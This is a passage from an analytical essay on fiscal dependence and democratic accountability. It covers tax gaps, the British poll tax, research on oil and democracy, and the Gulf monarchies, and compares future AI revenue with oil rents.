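A tax gap is the difference between what people and companies legally owe and what they pay. It has the advantage of measuring conduct instead of opinions. The IRS puts the American gap for 2022 at $696 billion, before counting late payments and money collected through enforcement, and says that taxpayers paid 85 per cent of what they owed "voluntarily" and on time. The IRS counts tax withheld by employers as voluntary, so most of the 85 per cent reveals little about willingness to pay.

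The tax gap includes mistakes as well as deliberate evasion. It also includes $94 billion that people reported but did not pay on time, in some cases because they didn't have the money. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, separately estimates fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The width of that range shows how little anyone knows about taxpayers' motives.

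The gap can also change without any change in people's honesty. If 90 per cent of a country's income is wages and 10 per cent is barely visible business income, then at the American misreporting rates people would hide 6.4 per cent of all income. If layoffs push workers into self-employment and the split becomes 80 to 20, the figure rises to 11.8 per cent.

The American series has a more serious problem as a measure of declining consent, because most of its projections assume that compliance has not changed since earlier audits. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) gives the years of those audits as 2014 to 2016 for individuals and 2005 to 2011 for large companies. When the IRS (2024) announced the 2022 figures, it pointed to the steady 85 per cent compliance rate and attributed the larger gap to economic growth and changes in sources of income, not to taxpayers' behaviour.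 But the steady rate is largely a result of the assumption, and the projections would mostly have missed a widespread rise in cheating that began in 2020.

A fall in IRS enforcement has given the United States something close to a test of quasi-voluntary compliance. Cohn (2026), in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*, reports that taxpayers paid $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025, 13.2 per cent more than two years earlier. People may keep paying when they have less to fear, or the increase may just reflect inflation, growth and withholding. An updated tax gap estimate was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). Only audits of recent returns could settle whether compliance held up as enforcement fell.

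### Who sends in the money

Another approach is to count the people who send tax to the government themselves, whatever their motives. The number comes from tax records, so it doesn't depend on honest survey answers. Anna Milanez, an OECD economist, estimated in 2017 that businesses sent in almost four-fifths of tax revenue in 24 OECD countries, counting both their own taxes and what they withheld from others. That leaves about a fifth sent in by everyone else.

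This measures people's opportunity to withhold tax, not their willingness to pay it. It also classifies some taxpayers in a slightly odd way. A café owner who sends in VAT and her waiters' income tax counts as a business, although she is a citizen who could join a tax strike. Someone who owes tax on a house may have to pay it himself but can't hide the house.

### Legitimacy without payment in Freetown

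If people pay because they think a government is legitimate, making it more legitimate should bring in more tax. *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States* (Grieco, Kamara and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, where a property tax reform had just multiplied the total that owners owed by five.

The researchers randomly chose half of 3,618 property owners and invited them to town halls held in WhatsApp groups. Each group discussed its area's problems, raised them with local politicians and voted on how to spend about $1,500 there. The city delivered the chosen projects about six months later. Owners outside the groups benefited from the same projects, so any difference between the two halves came from taking part and from a phone call telling participants that the work was done.

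Seven months after the town halls, participants had a better opinion of the government on all nine measures, including its responsiveness, its services and the mayor's performance. The improvement held among both the mayor's supporters and opponents. But on average, participants were no more likely than non-participants to pay their property tax.

That average combined two opposite effects. The share who paid rose by 7.4 percentage points among supporters of the mayor's party, from about 23 to 31 per cent, and fell by 4.0 points among everyone else. Grieco and colleagues think people learned at the town halls that the mayor championed the tax reform and her rivals opposed it, and then moved towards their own party's position. Opponents became less willing to fund the city government even though their opinion of it improved.

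A survey of legitimacy would therefore have predicted the wrong result for a large part of the city. Levi could reply that the experiment met only one of her conditions. Most owners didn't pay, even among the mayor's supporters, so nobody had much reason to believe that others were contributing. That defence is reasonable, but if it is right, approval of a government is a poor guide to whether people will pay their taxes. The Congolese campaign that Weigel studied sent out tax collectors instead, and it did raise payment.

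### The British poll tax

Citizens of a rich country can still refuse a tax in large numbers if its design lets them. In 1989 in Scotland, and in 1990 in England and Wales, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the property tax that helped pay for local councils with the Community Charge, or poll tax. Each council charged every adult the same amount regardless of wealth, with reductions for people on low incomes. Employers did not deduct the tax from wages, so councils had to bill millions of people who had never paid a local tax directly and wait for them to pay.

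Many people didn't pay the poll tax. Local anti-poll-tax unions, the first of which formed in Glasgow in 1987, encouraged people to refuse and supported them in court. Campaigners put the number of non-payers at up to 18 million, out of roughly 40 million liable adults. Around 20 million people received a court summons over the life of the tax. These figures overstate deliberate refusal because they include people who couldn't afford the bill and people who paid late, but the courts could not handle so many cases quickly, whatever the motive. Councils raised the charge to cover the shortfall, which angered those still paying.

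Thatcher resigned in November 1990, and the following spring her successor's government announced that it would abolish the poll tax. Non-payment was not the only reason. A demonstration in London had turned into a riot, the Conservatives were losing by-elections, and the party was also divided over Europe. If the tax had been deducted from wages, the same anger would still have made Conservative MPs fear for their seats, but councils would have received their money.

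In 1991 the government also raised VAT from 15 to 17.5 per cent to pay for lower poll tax bills, moving part of the burden to a tax that shoppers barely notice. The refusers succeeded in ending the poll tax, but the Council Tax that replaced it in 1993 was much harder to refuse because it is based on the value of homes, which can't move or drop off a register. In 2014–15, councils collected 97 per cent of it within the year.

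### When the state would miss the money

High tax morale is evidence that people consent to being governed and taxed. That consent gives them leverage only if withdrawing it would cost the government a lot of money. A rough measure of this leverage is an estimate of how much revenue the government would lose if people paid only when forced.

The table does so for an invented country. Without taxpayers' goodwill, the country would lose 2 per cent of its tax on wages and 60 per cent of its tax on self-reported income. Automated audits then cut the loss on self-reported income to 15 per cent. In the last column, companies also take over much of the tax burden from workers.

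| | Today | With automated audits | With automated audits and more corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Revenue from self-reported income | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Revenue from companies and other sources | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| Revenue lost if people paid only when forced | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| People who say cheating is never justifiable | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The government's need for its citizens' goodwill falls by more than four-fifths, but the survey result doesn't change. The tax gap might even shrink, which most finance ministries would report as an improvement.

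Tax authorities have already begun to automate enforcement. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, says that an IRS research programme he set up uses machine learning to find underreported tax more accurately. Better detection has benefits, especially for honest sole traders whose competitors cheat. But it also removes a way for citizens to resist their government without an election or a lawyer.

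A government that relied more on large firms for tax would still need them to report honestly, and automation might make that harder to ensure. Kleven and two co-authors argue that large employers report honestly partly because any of their many employees could expose false accounts. A company with very few staff would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

To track the change, a government could repeat the Danish experiment every few years and publish how much of its revenue comes from income only the taxpayer can report.

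## Whether oil and other resource rents weaken democracy

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens. A state that exports oil can spend heavily while taxing lightly, so it depends less on its people's willingness to pay, and the wells need few workers. Many such states are autocracies, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil is the reason. Their research is the nearest thing to evidence about what happens when a government comes to need its people less.

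A rent is the income from something scarce minus the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to extract, including a normal profit for the driller, the rent is $50. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) credits Hussein Mahdavy with the modern meaning of "rentier state", a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the term to states where the rents go straight to the government and only a few people take part in generating them.

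### How oil could keep rulers in power

Ross drew three explanations from earlier research. The best known, which he calls the rentier effect, is tax bargaining in reverse. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so they ask less of it. It can also win support with jobs and subsidies, and may use the money to stop independent unions or business associations from forming.

Oil money also pays for police and soldiers, which Ross calls the repression effect. The last explanation is the modernization effect. Growth usually moves people into factories and offices, where they gain specialised skills and some bargaining power, but oil can make a country rich without this change.

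Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. The estimated harm from the same oil discovery was smaller in a richer country, largely because he measured oil exports relative to the size of the economy.

Ross tested the explanations by adding a measure of each to the equation and checking whether the estimated effect of oil shrank. If oil weakens democracy partly by keeping taxes low, for example, the effect should shrink once taxes are included. It shrank by 17 per cent with taxes, 7 per cent with government consumption and 6 per cent with military spending. These modest reductions left most of the link unexplained. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers. A larger industrial workforce was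 associated with more democracy, but there was only weak evidence that oil kept people out of industry.

### Measuring reliance on oil

Researchers measure a country's reliance on oil in several ways. Rents as a share of GDP show how much oil matters to the economy. Oil income per head is the value of oil production divided by the population. The resource share of revenue is the share of the government's income that comes from oil, gas or minerals. The table compares these measures for two invented countries, one of which nationalises its oil industry.

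| | Poor country, foreign company keeps most of the rent | Poor country after nationalisation | Rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | $2,000 | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Oil income per head | $500 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Rents as a share of GDP | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Government's oil revenue per head | $50 | $300 | $6,000 |
| Government's other revenue per head | $100 | $100 | $34,000 |
| Resource share of revenue | 33% | 75% | 15% |

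The rich country has 20 times as much oil income per head as the poor one, but after nationalisation the poor country's government relies on oil five times as heavily. Nationalisation changes neither of the other two measures, because they count the oil regardless of who gets the money.

Measures that divide by GDP can also make oil seem to have caused bad government when the bad government came first. If a bad government ruins a country's other industries, oil's share of GDP rises even if oil production does not. Oil income per person avoids this problem but groups very different countries together. By that measure, the eleven large producers in 1960 included Canada and the United States as well as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

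### The dispute over two centuries of data

Oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was an absolute monarchy before it sold any oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this problem with country fixed effects, which compare each country only with its own baseline.

Suppose a kingdom scores 10 out of 100 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a neighbour without oil always scores 60. Comparing the two countries would attribute the 50-point gap to oil. A fixed-effects analysis, which uses only changes within each country, would find no effect because the kingdom's score never changed. This method removes the influence of anything permanent, such as geography or colonial history, but not of factors that change over time.

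Haber and Menaldo used data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. When they examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, democracy seemed to decline with resource wealth in only eight and to increase with it in 19. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his earlier study, that oil lost its statistical significance when he used fixed effects.

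Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil began to harm democracy around 1980. Before 1918 no country produced as much as $100 of oil per head, adjusted for inflation, and in 1949 only four did. Foreign companies kept much of the rent until governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated contracts, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. An average over two centuries therefore combines about 175 years in which most governments did not have the oil money with about 30 in which they did.

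Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7 per cent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7 per cent a year for countries without much oil and 1.6 per cent for countries with a lot. At those rates, a country's chance of becoming democratic during the 22 years would be about 56 per cent without much oil and 29 per cent with a lot.

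Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states by their own past alone. If oil states' average score rises from 30 to 35 while other countries' rises from 40 to 60, oil may still have reduced the oil states' gain by 15 points. This objection applies to the country-by-country part of Haber and Menaldo's work, but less to their main statistical model, which allowed for worldwide changes in each year.

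The effect after 1980 is not very large, and its size depends on the year chosen for the break. In one version of the model, an extra $2,600 of oil income per head lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. Many countries were also democratising in the 1980s, and anything else that kept oil states from doing so would look like an effect of oil.

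### Missing autocracies and Middle Eastern history

Autocracies publish less data than democracies, and most studies drop a country in any year for which a figure is missing. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, found that this practice distorted results on both sides of the debate. Ross's 2001 study left out many autocracies with little oil, which made oil look more harmful than it was. Haber and Menaldo left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never been democratic, which made oil look harmless.

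Lall reran the studies with multiple imputation, which fills each gap in the data with several plausible values estimated from the rest, repeats the analysis for each set and combines the results. The effect in Ross's 2001 study fell to a fifth of its size and became statistically insignificant once Lall accounted for region. Haber and Menaldo's positive association between oil income and democracy also disappeared. But the harmful effect after 1980 remained and grew by more than a third. Imputation is still an educated guess, and it can mislead if governments hide figures because of what the figures would reveal.

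Researchers still disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association worldwide that varied a good deal between regions and institutions. Combining studies can't remove a flaw that most of them share, such as autocracies missing from their data. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per head, even after 1980.

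The political scientists Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argue that a particular set of events in the Middle East and North Africa produced most of the pattern, and that researchers have mistaken this regional history for a global rule. Ross's figures give them some support. When he allowed for whatever else was distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by 60 per cent, which would reduce Kuwait's loss from 1.5 points to about 0.6. But the peninsula has so much oil that researchers can't cleanly separate the effect of oil from that of the region's history statistically.

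### After oil production peaks

If oil protects autocrats, they should weaken when production falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production per head had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the world became more democratic over the same decades.

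To allow for this, Andersen and colleagues compared each country with the general trend among the 36. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. The difference was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, but smaller and not statistically significant for those that peaked earlier, which fits the argument about nationalisation.

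The order of events also fits. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 per cent of GDP after ten years. Pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive over the first six or seven years, but state violence declined only after about ten years.

A revolution or war could cut oil production and change the government at the same time. Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result, partly because democracy scores were not already rising before oil production peaked. However, scores would not rise before a sudden revolution either. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and after the peak they mostly stopped falling further behind rather than catching up.

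### Does oil preserve whatever regime it finds?

Oil might make any government more secure, including a democratic one. In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz attribute this view to Kevin Morrison, Benjamin Smith and Jay Ulfelder. A dictator can use oil money to calm the poor, and an elected government can use it to spare the rich from higher taxes. Venezuela, for example, held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 with the help of oil money. If these scholars are right, oil states are mostly autocratic because most of them were autocratic when the money arrived.

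Lall's results support only half of this view. Morrison's 2009 study left out 82 countries because of missing data, including many oil producers that had moved towards autocracy. Lall filled in the missing data and found that oil revenue still prolonged dictatorships but made democracies slightly more likely to fail. Both effects appeared only after 1980. In data from a later book by Ross, the danger to democracies was statistically clear only where GDP per head was below $5,000. Researchers agree more widely about dictatorships, and *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) also states that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

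*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries that had oil shocks with a weighted average of countries that had not, chosen to resemble it before the shock. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison average, but countries that were already strongly democratic did not.

Norway is the standard example of a country whose democracy was not weakened by oil. It found large amounts of oil in 1969, when it already had free elections, independent courts and a capable civil service. Its fuel exports came to 13.5 per cent of GDP in 1995, a higher share than Ecuador's. The state takes most of the rent through a 78 per cent tax on oil profits and its own stakes in the fields, so private control of the money does not explain why Norway's democracy held up. It invests the proceeds abroad in a national fund, and since 2001 governments have aimed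 to spend only the fund's expected return. Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25 per cent VAT, so the government depends on taxpayers as well as oil.

Guyana is a less settled case. It began producing oil in December 2019. Three months later, election officials tried to declare a false victory for the governing coalition, and the opposition took office only after a recount and a five-month standoff. Oil may have given the coalition more reason to hold on to power, but governments in Guyana had rigged elections long before the country had oil.

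The new government has since made university tuition free and given every adult a cash grant of 100,000 Guyanese dollars, about US$480. President Irfaan Ali won a second term in 2025, and European Union observers of the election criticised the governing party's advantages as the incumbent. This could be the start of the rentier effect, or simply what voters want from a country that has suddenly become rich. Oil's political effects seem to build up over many years, so it is too early to tell.

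Guyana also shows why a country's rents are a poor guide to its government's income. Under the main contract, ExxonMobil and its partners can first take up to 75 per cent of production to recover their costs. The government gets half of what is left and a 2 per cent royalty, which together come to about 14.5 per cent of production while the companies are recovering the maximum. Its share should rise as they recover their investment.

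### How far AI resembles oil

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil because, like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments to lose much of their reason to invest in people. *Position* makes a similar comparison but wrongly claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman provide extensive public services, and a government funded by AI could do the same.

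AI is most like oil in needing few workers. Ross found that exports of food and other farm products did not have oil's harmful effect on democracy. He points out that farming employs many people and yields little rent, and that its income usually goes to private sellers before the state. A data centre is more like an oil field, because it costs a great deal to build but needs few staff to run. Whether AI will yield large rents is less certain. Scarce chips or electricity could keep prices well above costs, but in Price and Suresh's competitive scenarios there is little excess profit to capture.

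A bigger difference between oil and AI is ownership. In most countries the state owns the oil underground, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little damage to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the rent. By the same reasoning, AI profits would not free a government from depending on its citizens until it taxed those profits heavily or took over the companies. The AI equivalent of the nationalisations of the 1970s could therefore be a popular tax on AI profits, introduced to pay for pensions and hospitals. If governments left the profits untaxed, they would stay short of money and the companies would have more of the power.

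AI income is also harder to tax than oil income, because companies can report it in another country, whereas an oil field can't be moved. *Position* proposes to solve this with a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text that AI models process. The government would collect it where customers use the AI, and businesses buying AI for their own operations would be exempt. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar it billed.

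A tax on residents' use of AI services would work more like VAT than an oil royalty, because it would fall on final customers. Companies would probably pass much of it on in higher prices, so the government would still need its residents to have money to spend. An oil exporter doesn't depend on its residents' spending in this way, because foreigners buy the oil. A country that taxed the profits from selling AI services abroad would be much closer to a rentier state than one that taxed its own residents' use of them.

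Most rich countries already have voters who can remove their government, as Norway did when it found oil. This is the best reason to expect them to handle AI revenue better than most oil states have handled oil revenue. But Norway's oil money came on top of taxes on work, and most Norwegian adults kept their jobs. AI could bring in new revenue by eliminating the jobs that now supply much of the existing revenue. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large rent, but it doesn't show whether one can survive when the state no longer needs its workers.

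Oil also runs out, and evidence from the 36 countries past peak oil production suggests that rulers may then have to give citizens more say. AI income has no comparable limit, so a government that came to depend on it might never need revenue from its taxpayers again.

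## The Gulf monarchies, where states need little tax or labour from citizens

Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) form the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Their governments have needed little from their citizens for decades, because oil and gas fund much of what they do and foreigners do most of the work in private firms. Foreign workers fill roughly the role that machines would in an automated economy, so these states are the nearest existing case of governments that could largely do without their citizens' taxes and labour.

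The table takes government finances from the IMF's *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025) and VAT rates from The New Arab's *In GCC first, Oman introduces income tax for expats and locals* (2025). Population and job figures come from *GCC*, a set of tables by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. Qatar and the UAE don't publish counts of their citizens, so their population shares are 2022 estimates from De Bel-Air's *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (2025). Most other figures are for 2024.

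| | Deficit without oil and gas (% of non-oil GDP) | Citizens' share of population | Citizens' share of private-sector jobs | VAT (mid-2025) | Elected national body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 17 | 47% | 18% (2023) | 10% | Lower house, checked by an appointed upper house |
| Kuwait | 82 | 32% | 4% | None | None since May 2024 |
| Oman | 31 | 57% | 22% | 5% | Consultative council |
| Qatar | 31 | 12% | 0.6% | None | None |
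| Saudi Arabia | 25 | 56% | 20% | 15% | None |
| UAE | 14 | 13% | Not published | 5% | Half of an advisory council |

The first column shows the deficit, before interest payments, that each government would have run without its oil and gas revenue. Kuwait's would have been too large for any plausible tax on its residents to close. Energy provides over 90 per cent of Kuwait's government revenue and 74 per cent of Oman's. A small deficit doesn't prove that a government relies on its citizens, because foreigners also pay VAT and fees. In the UAE, foreigners make up about seven eighths of the population. All these figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, which restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

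### How the money reaches citizens

Producing oil takes few people. Ahmed (2012), in *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC*, put the oil and gas industry at less than 3 per cent of the region's labour force. Governments pass some of the oil income on to citizens through public jobs, free services and cheap electricity, water and fuel. Kuwait has no personal income tax, and about 70 per cent of Kuwaitis work in the public sector, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that rates political systems. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* puts the share at 85 per cent and adds that wages and subsidies take up about 80 per cent of the national budget.

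A public salary in Kuwait is partly a way of sharing out oil money, and the government might not lose much if the recipient stayed at home. Oil workers are an exception. Their strike in April 2016 cut Kuwait's oil output by more than half, although the union called it off after three days without winning a clear concession.

Citizens do more private work in some of the other states. The figure in The Times Kuwait's *Gulf nationals hold majority of government workforce at 83.5%* is the share of government posts held by citizens, not the share of working citizens who have government jobs. GLMM's counts suggest that about half of the 5.6 million citizens in the region's workforce had private jobs in 2022, and more than three quarters of those were Saudis. The idea that Gulf citizens are idle is least accurate for Saudi Arabia, the largest of the six states.

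Even a private job can be a form of state support. The number of Emiratis working in private firms rose from about 35,000 in 2020 to 132,000 in 2024, while the government was making larger companies hire citizens or pay a fine. If a company would rather have hired somebody else, the job is better evidence that the citizen depends on the state than that the economy needs the citizen's labour.

### Good services and little say

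Oman had three public schools in 1970 and 1,269 in 2024. More than 97 per cent of adults can read, and everyone has electricity. Yet Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report — Oman* (2026) gives the country 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score, for its elected representatives' power to govern. The sultan appoints all ministers and can dissolve the elected council whenever he likes.

Oman's schools count against the prediction that governments stop investing in people once they no longer need their taxes. But Sultan Qaboos, who took power in 1970 during a civil war in the southern province of Dhofar, had another reason to spend, because he needed to keep Omanis from joining the rebels. The Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that development programmes helped him neutralise threats to his rule. A government with better surveillance and automated weapons might not have to worry about people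 joining a rebellion.

The provision is also uneven. Oman's most advanced hospitals are concentrated in the capital, and many young people can't find work.

### Indispensable workers without leverage

Migrants in the Gulf do essential work, but this does not give them much leverage. They hold between about three quarters and 99 per cent of private-sector jobs. Without them, construction would stop and many homes, shops and hospitals would have no staff.

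Migrant workers have almost no say because they can't easily stop work together. Their right to stay usually depends on having a job, and Gulf governments class foreign residents as temporary workers, however long they have lived there. In Kuwait, migrants can't form unions or strike, and the law bars them from demonstrating. Those who protest anyway risk deportation, and recruiters can replace them with workers from abroad.

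The Saudi economy could not have run without foreign workers as a group, but it could lose more than two million of them and later recruit replacements. The number of foreigners in its private sector fell from 8.5 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2021, then rose to 9.4 million by 2024, according to GLMM. De Bel-Air attributes an earlier part of the regional decline to deportation campaigns and higher fees for work and residence permits. The pandemic then reduced numbers further.

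Migrants have sometimes gained leverage through their home governments. In 2018, the Philippines banned its citizens from taking new jobs in Kuwait after a murdered Filipina maid's body was found in a freezer there. Within months, Kuwait signed an agreement that forbade employers to confiscate Filipino workers' passports. The Philippine government could withhold thousands of workers at once without anyone being deported for it, which the maids could not do themselves.

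A measure of dependence on labour would therefore be badly misleading as a measure of workers' power, because it would rank a Nepali builder in Qatar above a Qatari civil servant.

### Why Kuwait had a parliament and the Emirates did not

In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb compared Kuwait with the UAE. Both had great oil wealth per citizen, family rule and a mostly foreign workforce. But Kuwait's elected National Assembly could question ministers and vote them out, while the UAE had only an advisory council. Oil wealth alone therefore can't determine how much say citizens have.

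Herb attributes the difference largely to the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait when Kuwait became independent in 1961. A ruler facing a much larger neighbour had reason to want his people's support. Kuwait also had a tradition to build on, which Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* traces to short-lived elected councils in 1921 and 1938. The chairman of the 1938 council was later the ruler when Kuwait adopted its constitution.

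Kuwaitis used their parliament to protect their share of the oil money. It blocked VAT and cuts to public wages and subsidies, and after 2017 it also blocked a new law to let the government borrow. Herb argues that MPs had little reason to promote private business because most of their voters worked for the state. Emirati rulers had no such voters to satisfy, so they could build up trade, property and tourism. Non-oil exports are now worth over 60 per cent of GDP in the UAE and 5 to 7 per cent in Kuwait. Parliament probably explains only part of this gap, since Dubai had much less oil than Kuwait and needed other business sooner.

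The assembly's powers were limited. Up to 15 unelected ministers sat in it alongside 50 elected members, and it could not oversee the authority that manages Kuwait's huge savings. Even so, for much of six decades Kuwaitis could stop policies they disliked while paying almost no tax. This is good evidence for the objection that a vote can give people leverage over a government that needs nothing else from them.

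### The suspension of Kuwait's parliament

The evidence became less reassuring in 2024. In April, opposition candidates won 29 of the 50 elected seats in Kuwait's assembly. On 10 May, before the new assembly had met, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah suspended it for up to four years. He also suspended seven articles of the constitution, including the one that prohibits suspending the constitution.

The emir blamed gridlock. Since 2020, ten cabinets had resigned and Kuwait had held four elections. But he could also now act without parliament. He appointed a crown prince without the parliamentary approval that the constitution had required, and in March 2025 he allowed the government to borrow up to 30 billion dinars ($97 billion).

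The government also began stripping people of their citizenship. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites estimates of up to 42,000 people, about 2.7 per cent of all citizens. Clingendael's *Kuwait after May 2024* (2026) reports that the campaign has fallen disproportionately on women who used to hold another nationality. Political opponents and tribal figures linked to the opposition have also lost their citizenship. This saves Kuwait's government money because it has fewer people to provide for, whereas a government that lived on income tax would lose revenue.

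Kuwait's emir had promised a committee to review the constitution within six months, but more than a year later he had not formed one. Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reported that a decree in August 2026 took away naturalised Kuwaitis' right to vote or stand for election. In September, Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced several former MPs to prison. Their offences included "challenging the rights and powers of the Emir" and spreading false news, according to Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). The court also overturned the acquittals of 15 other people, most of them former MPs, but did not sentence them. Some of the cases concerned posts criticising compulsory fingerprinting.

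Kuwaitis reacted quietly to the suspension, at least in public. Some were tired of the gridlock too. Previous emirs had suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and each time former MPs and civic groups took years to build pressure for its return. A pro-democracy movement was already in a standoff with the government when Iraq invaded in August 1990. Two months later the exiled ruling family met prominent Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia. After the war the United States pressed the emir to restore the assembly, and Kuwait held elections in 1992. The ruling family restored the parliament when it badly needed support from its own people and from a foreign army.

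Kuwait's recent experience suggests that the right to vote is insecure when the government needs little tax or labour from voters. It is only one case, though, and the emir never owed his position to an election. He could suspend a troublesome parliament without abolishing the source of his own authority, which a prime minister could not do.

### Taxation returns

Gulf governments have begun to tax again because oil revenue is unreliable. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced VAT at 5 per cent in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate during the pandemic. Bahrain and Oman introduced VAT later. Kuwait and Qatar had also agreed to introduce it but had not done so by mid-2025. By then, the Kuwaiti government had not needed parliament's consent for a year.

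Oman will introduce the region's first personal income tax in January 2028. Omanis and foreigners who earn more than 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year will pay 5 per cent. They are roughly the top 1 per cent, and officials have stressed that the other 99 per cent of the population will not pay. The government expects the tax to raise less than 0.5 per cent of GDP. AGSI's *The Taxman Cometh to the Gulf* describes it as unlikely to change Oman's political economy much.

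If taxation leads people to demand representation, such demands should eventually appear in these countries. In May 2021, a month after VAT began in Oman, people across the country protested for jobs, less inequality and real law-making powers for the elected council. The timing fits tax bargaining, but youth unemployment was a long-standing grievance, and Omanis had made similar demands in 2011, when there was no VAT. Saudi Arabia has the highest VAT rate of the six monarchies but no elected national body, and its rulers have not conceded an election or a vote on the budget.

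A sceptic could conclude that Gulf rulers can tax their people without giving them a say, but a supporter of tax bargaining could reply that nobody has really tested the idea there, because VAT is a tax people stop noticing, foreigners pay a good part of it, and protesters risk prison. Rulers have also tried to offset the burden. Days after introducing VAT in 2018, the Saudi king granted public employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month. The government didn't yet need the money badly enough to ignore their anger. When it did, in 2020, it withdrew the allowance and raised VAT together.

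The supporter's reply seems correct but incomplete, and Oman's income tax won't settle the question because so few Omanis will pay it. A broad tax on citizens' wages would be a much better test. No Gulf government has tried one, perhaps because rulers fear the result, or perhaps only because they don't yet need the revenue.

### When rulers gave way

Gulf citizens have won the most when unrest seemed likely. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion for housing, wages, jobs and benefits after only small protests at home. Oman's sultan promised 50,000 jobs, dismissed ministers protesters considered corrupt, and slightly increased the elected council's powers. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars in January, and the prime minister resigned in November after protesters stormed the parliament building.

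These concessions show that the rulers responded to their citizens even though they did not need their taxes. But the rulers mostly gave money and jobs, which they could later cut, and kept control of who governed. Bahrain, which had less oil money to hand out, offered each family 1,000 dinars in February 2011 and cleared the main protest camp by force in March, after Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support the government.

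## Whether policy follows majority or elite opinion

Political scientists measure a democracy's responsiveness by comparing opinion polls with the laws that follow. According to the most famous comparison, average Americans have almost no influence on what their government does. Other researchers have disputed that conclusion for a decade, mostly using the same data.

### Matching polls to laws

Researchers collect survey questions about specific proposals, such as a higher minimum wage, and estimate how many people in each income group supported each one. They then check whether the government adopted each proposal, and use a regression to estimate how much the chance of adoption rises with one group's support when the other groups' support stays the same.

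Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, applied this method to 1,779 questions from American surveys between 1981 and 2002. They counted a proposal as adopted if the change took place within four years. People on the median income stood for average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile, whose income is higher than that of nine in ten others, stood for the economic elite. Gilens and Page also recorded which of 43 powerful organisations and industries supported or opposed each proposal. In simplified form, their equation is:

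$$\text{chance of adoption} = a + b_1 M + b_2 E + b_3 G$$

Here $M$ is support among average citizens, $E$ is support among the elite and $G$ is the balance of interest groups, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the coefficients when the equation includes each variable alone and when it includes all three.

| | On its own | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens ($b_1$) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
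| Economic elite ($b_2$) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups ($b_3$) | 0.59 | 0.56 |

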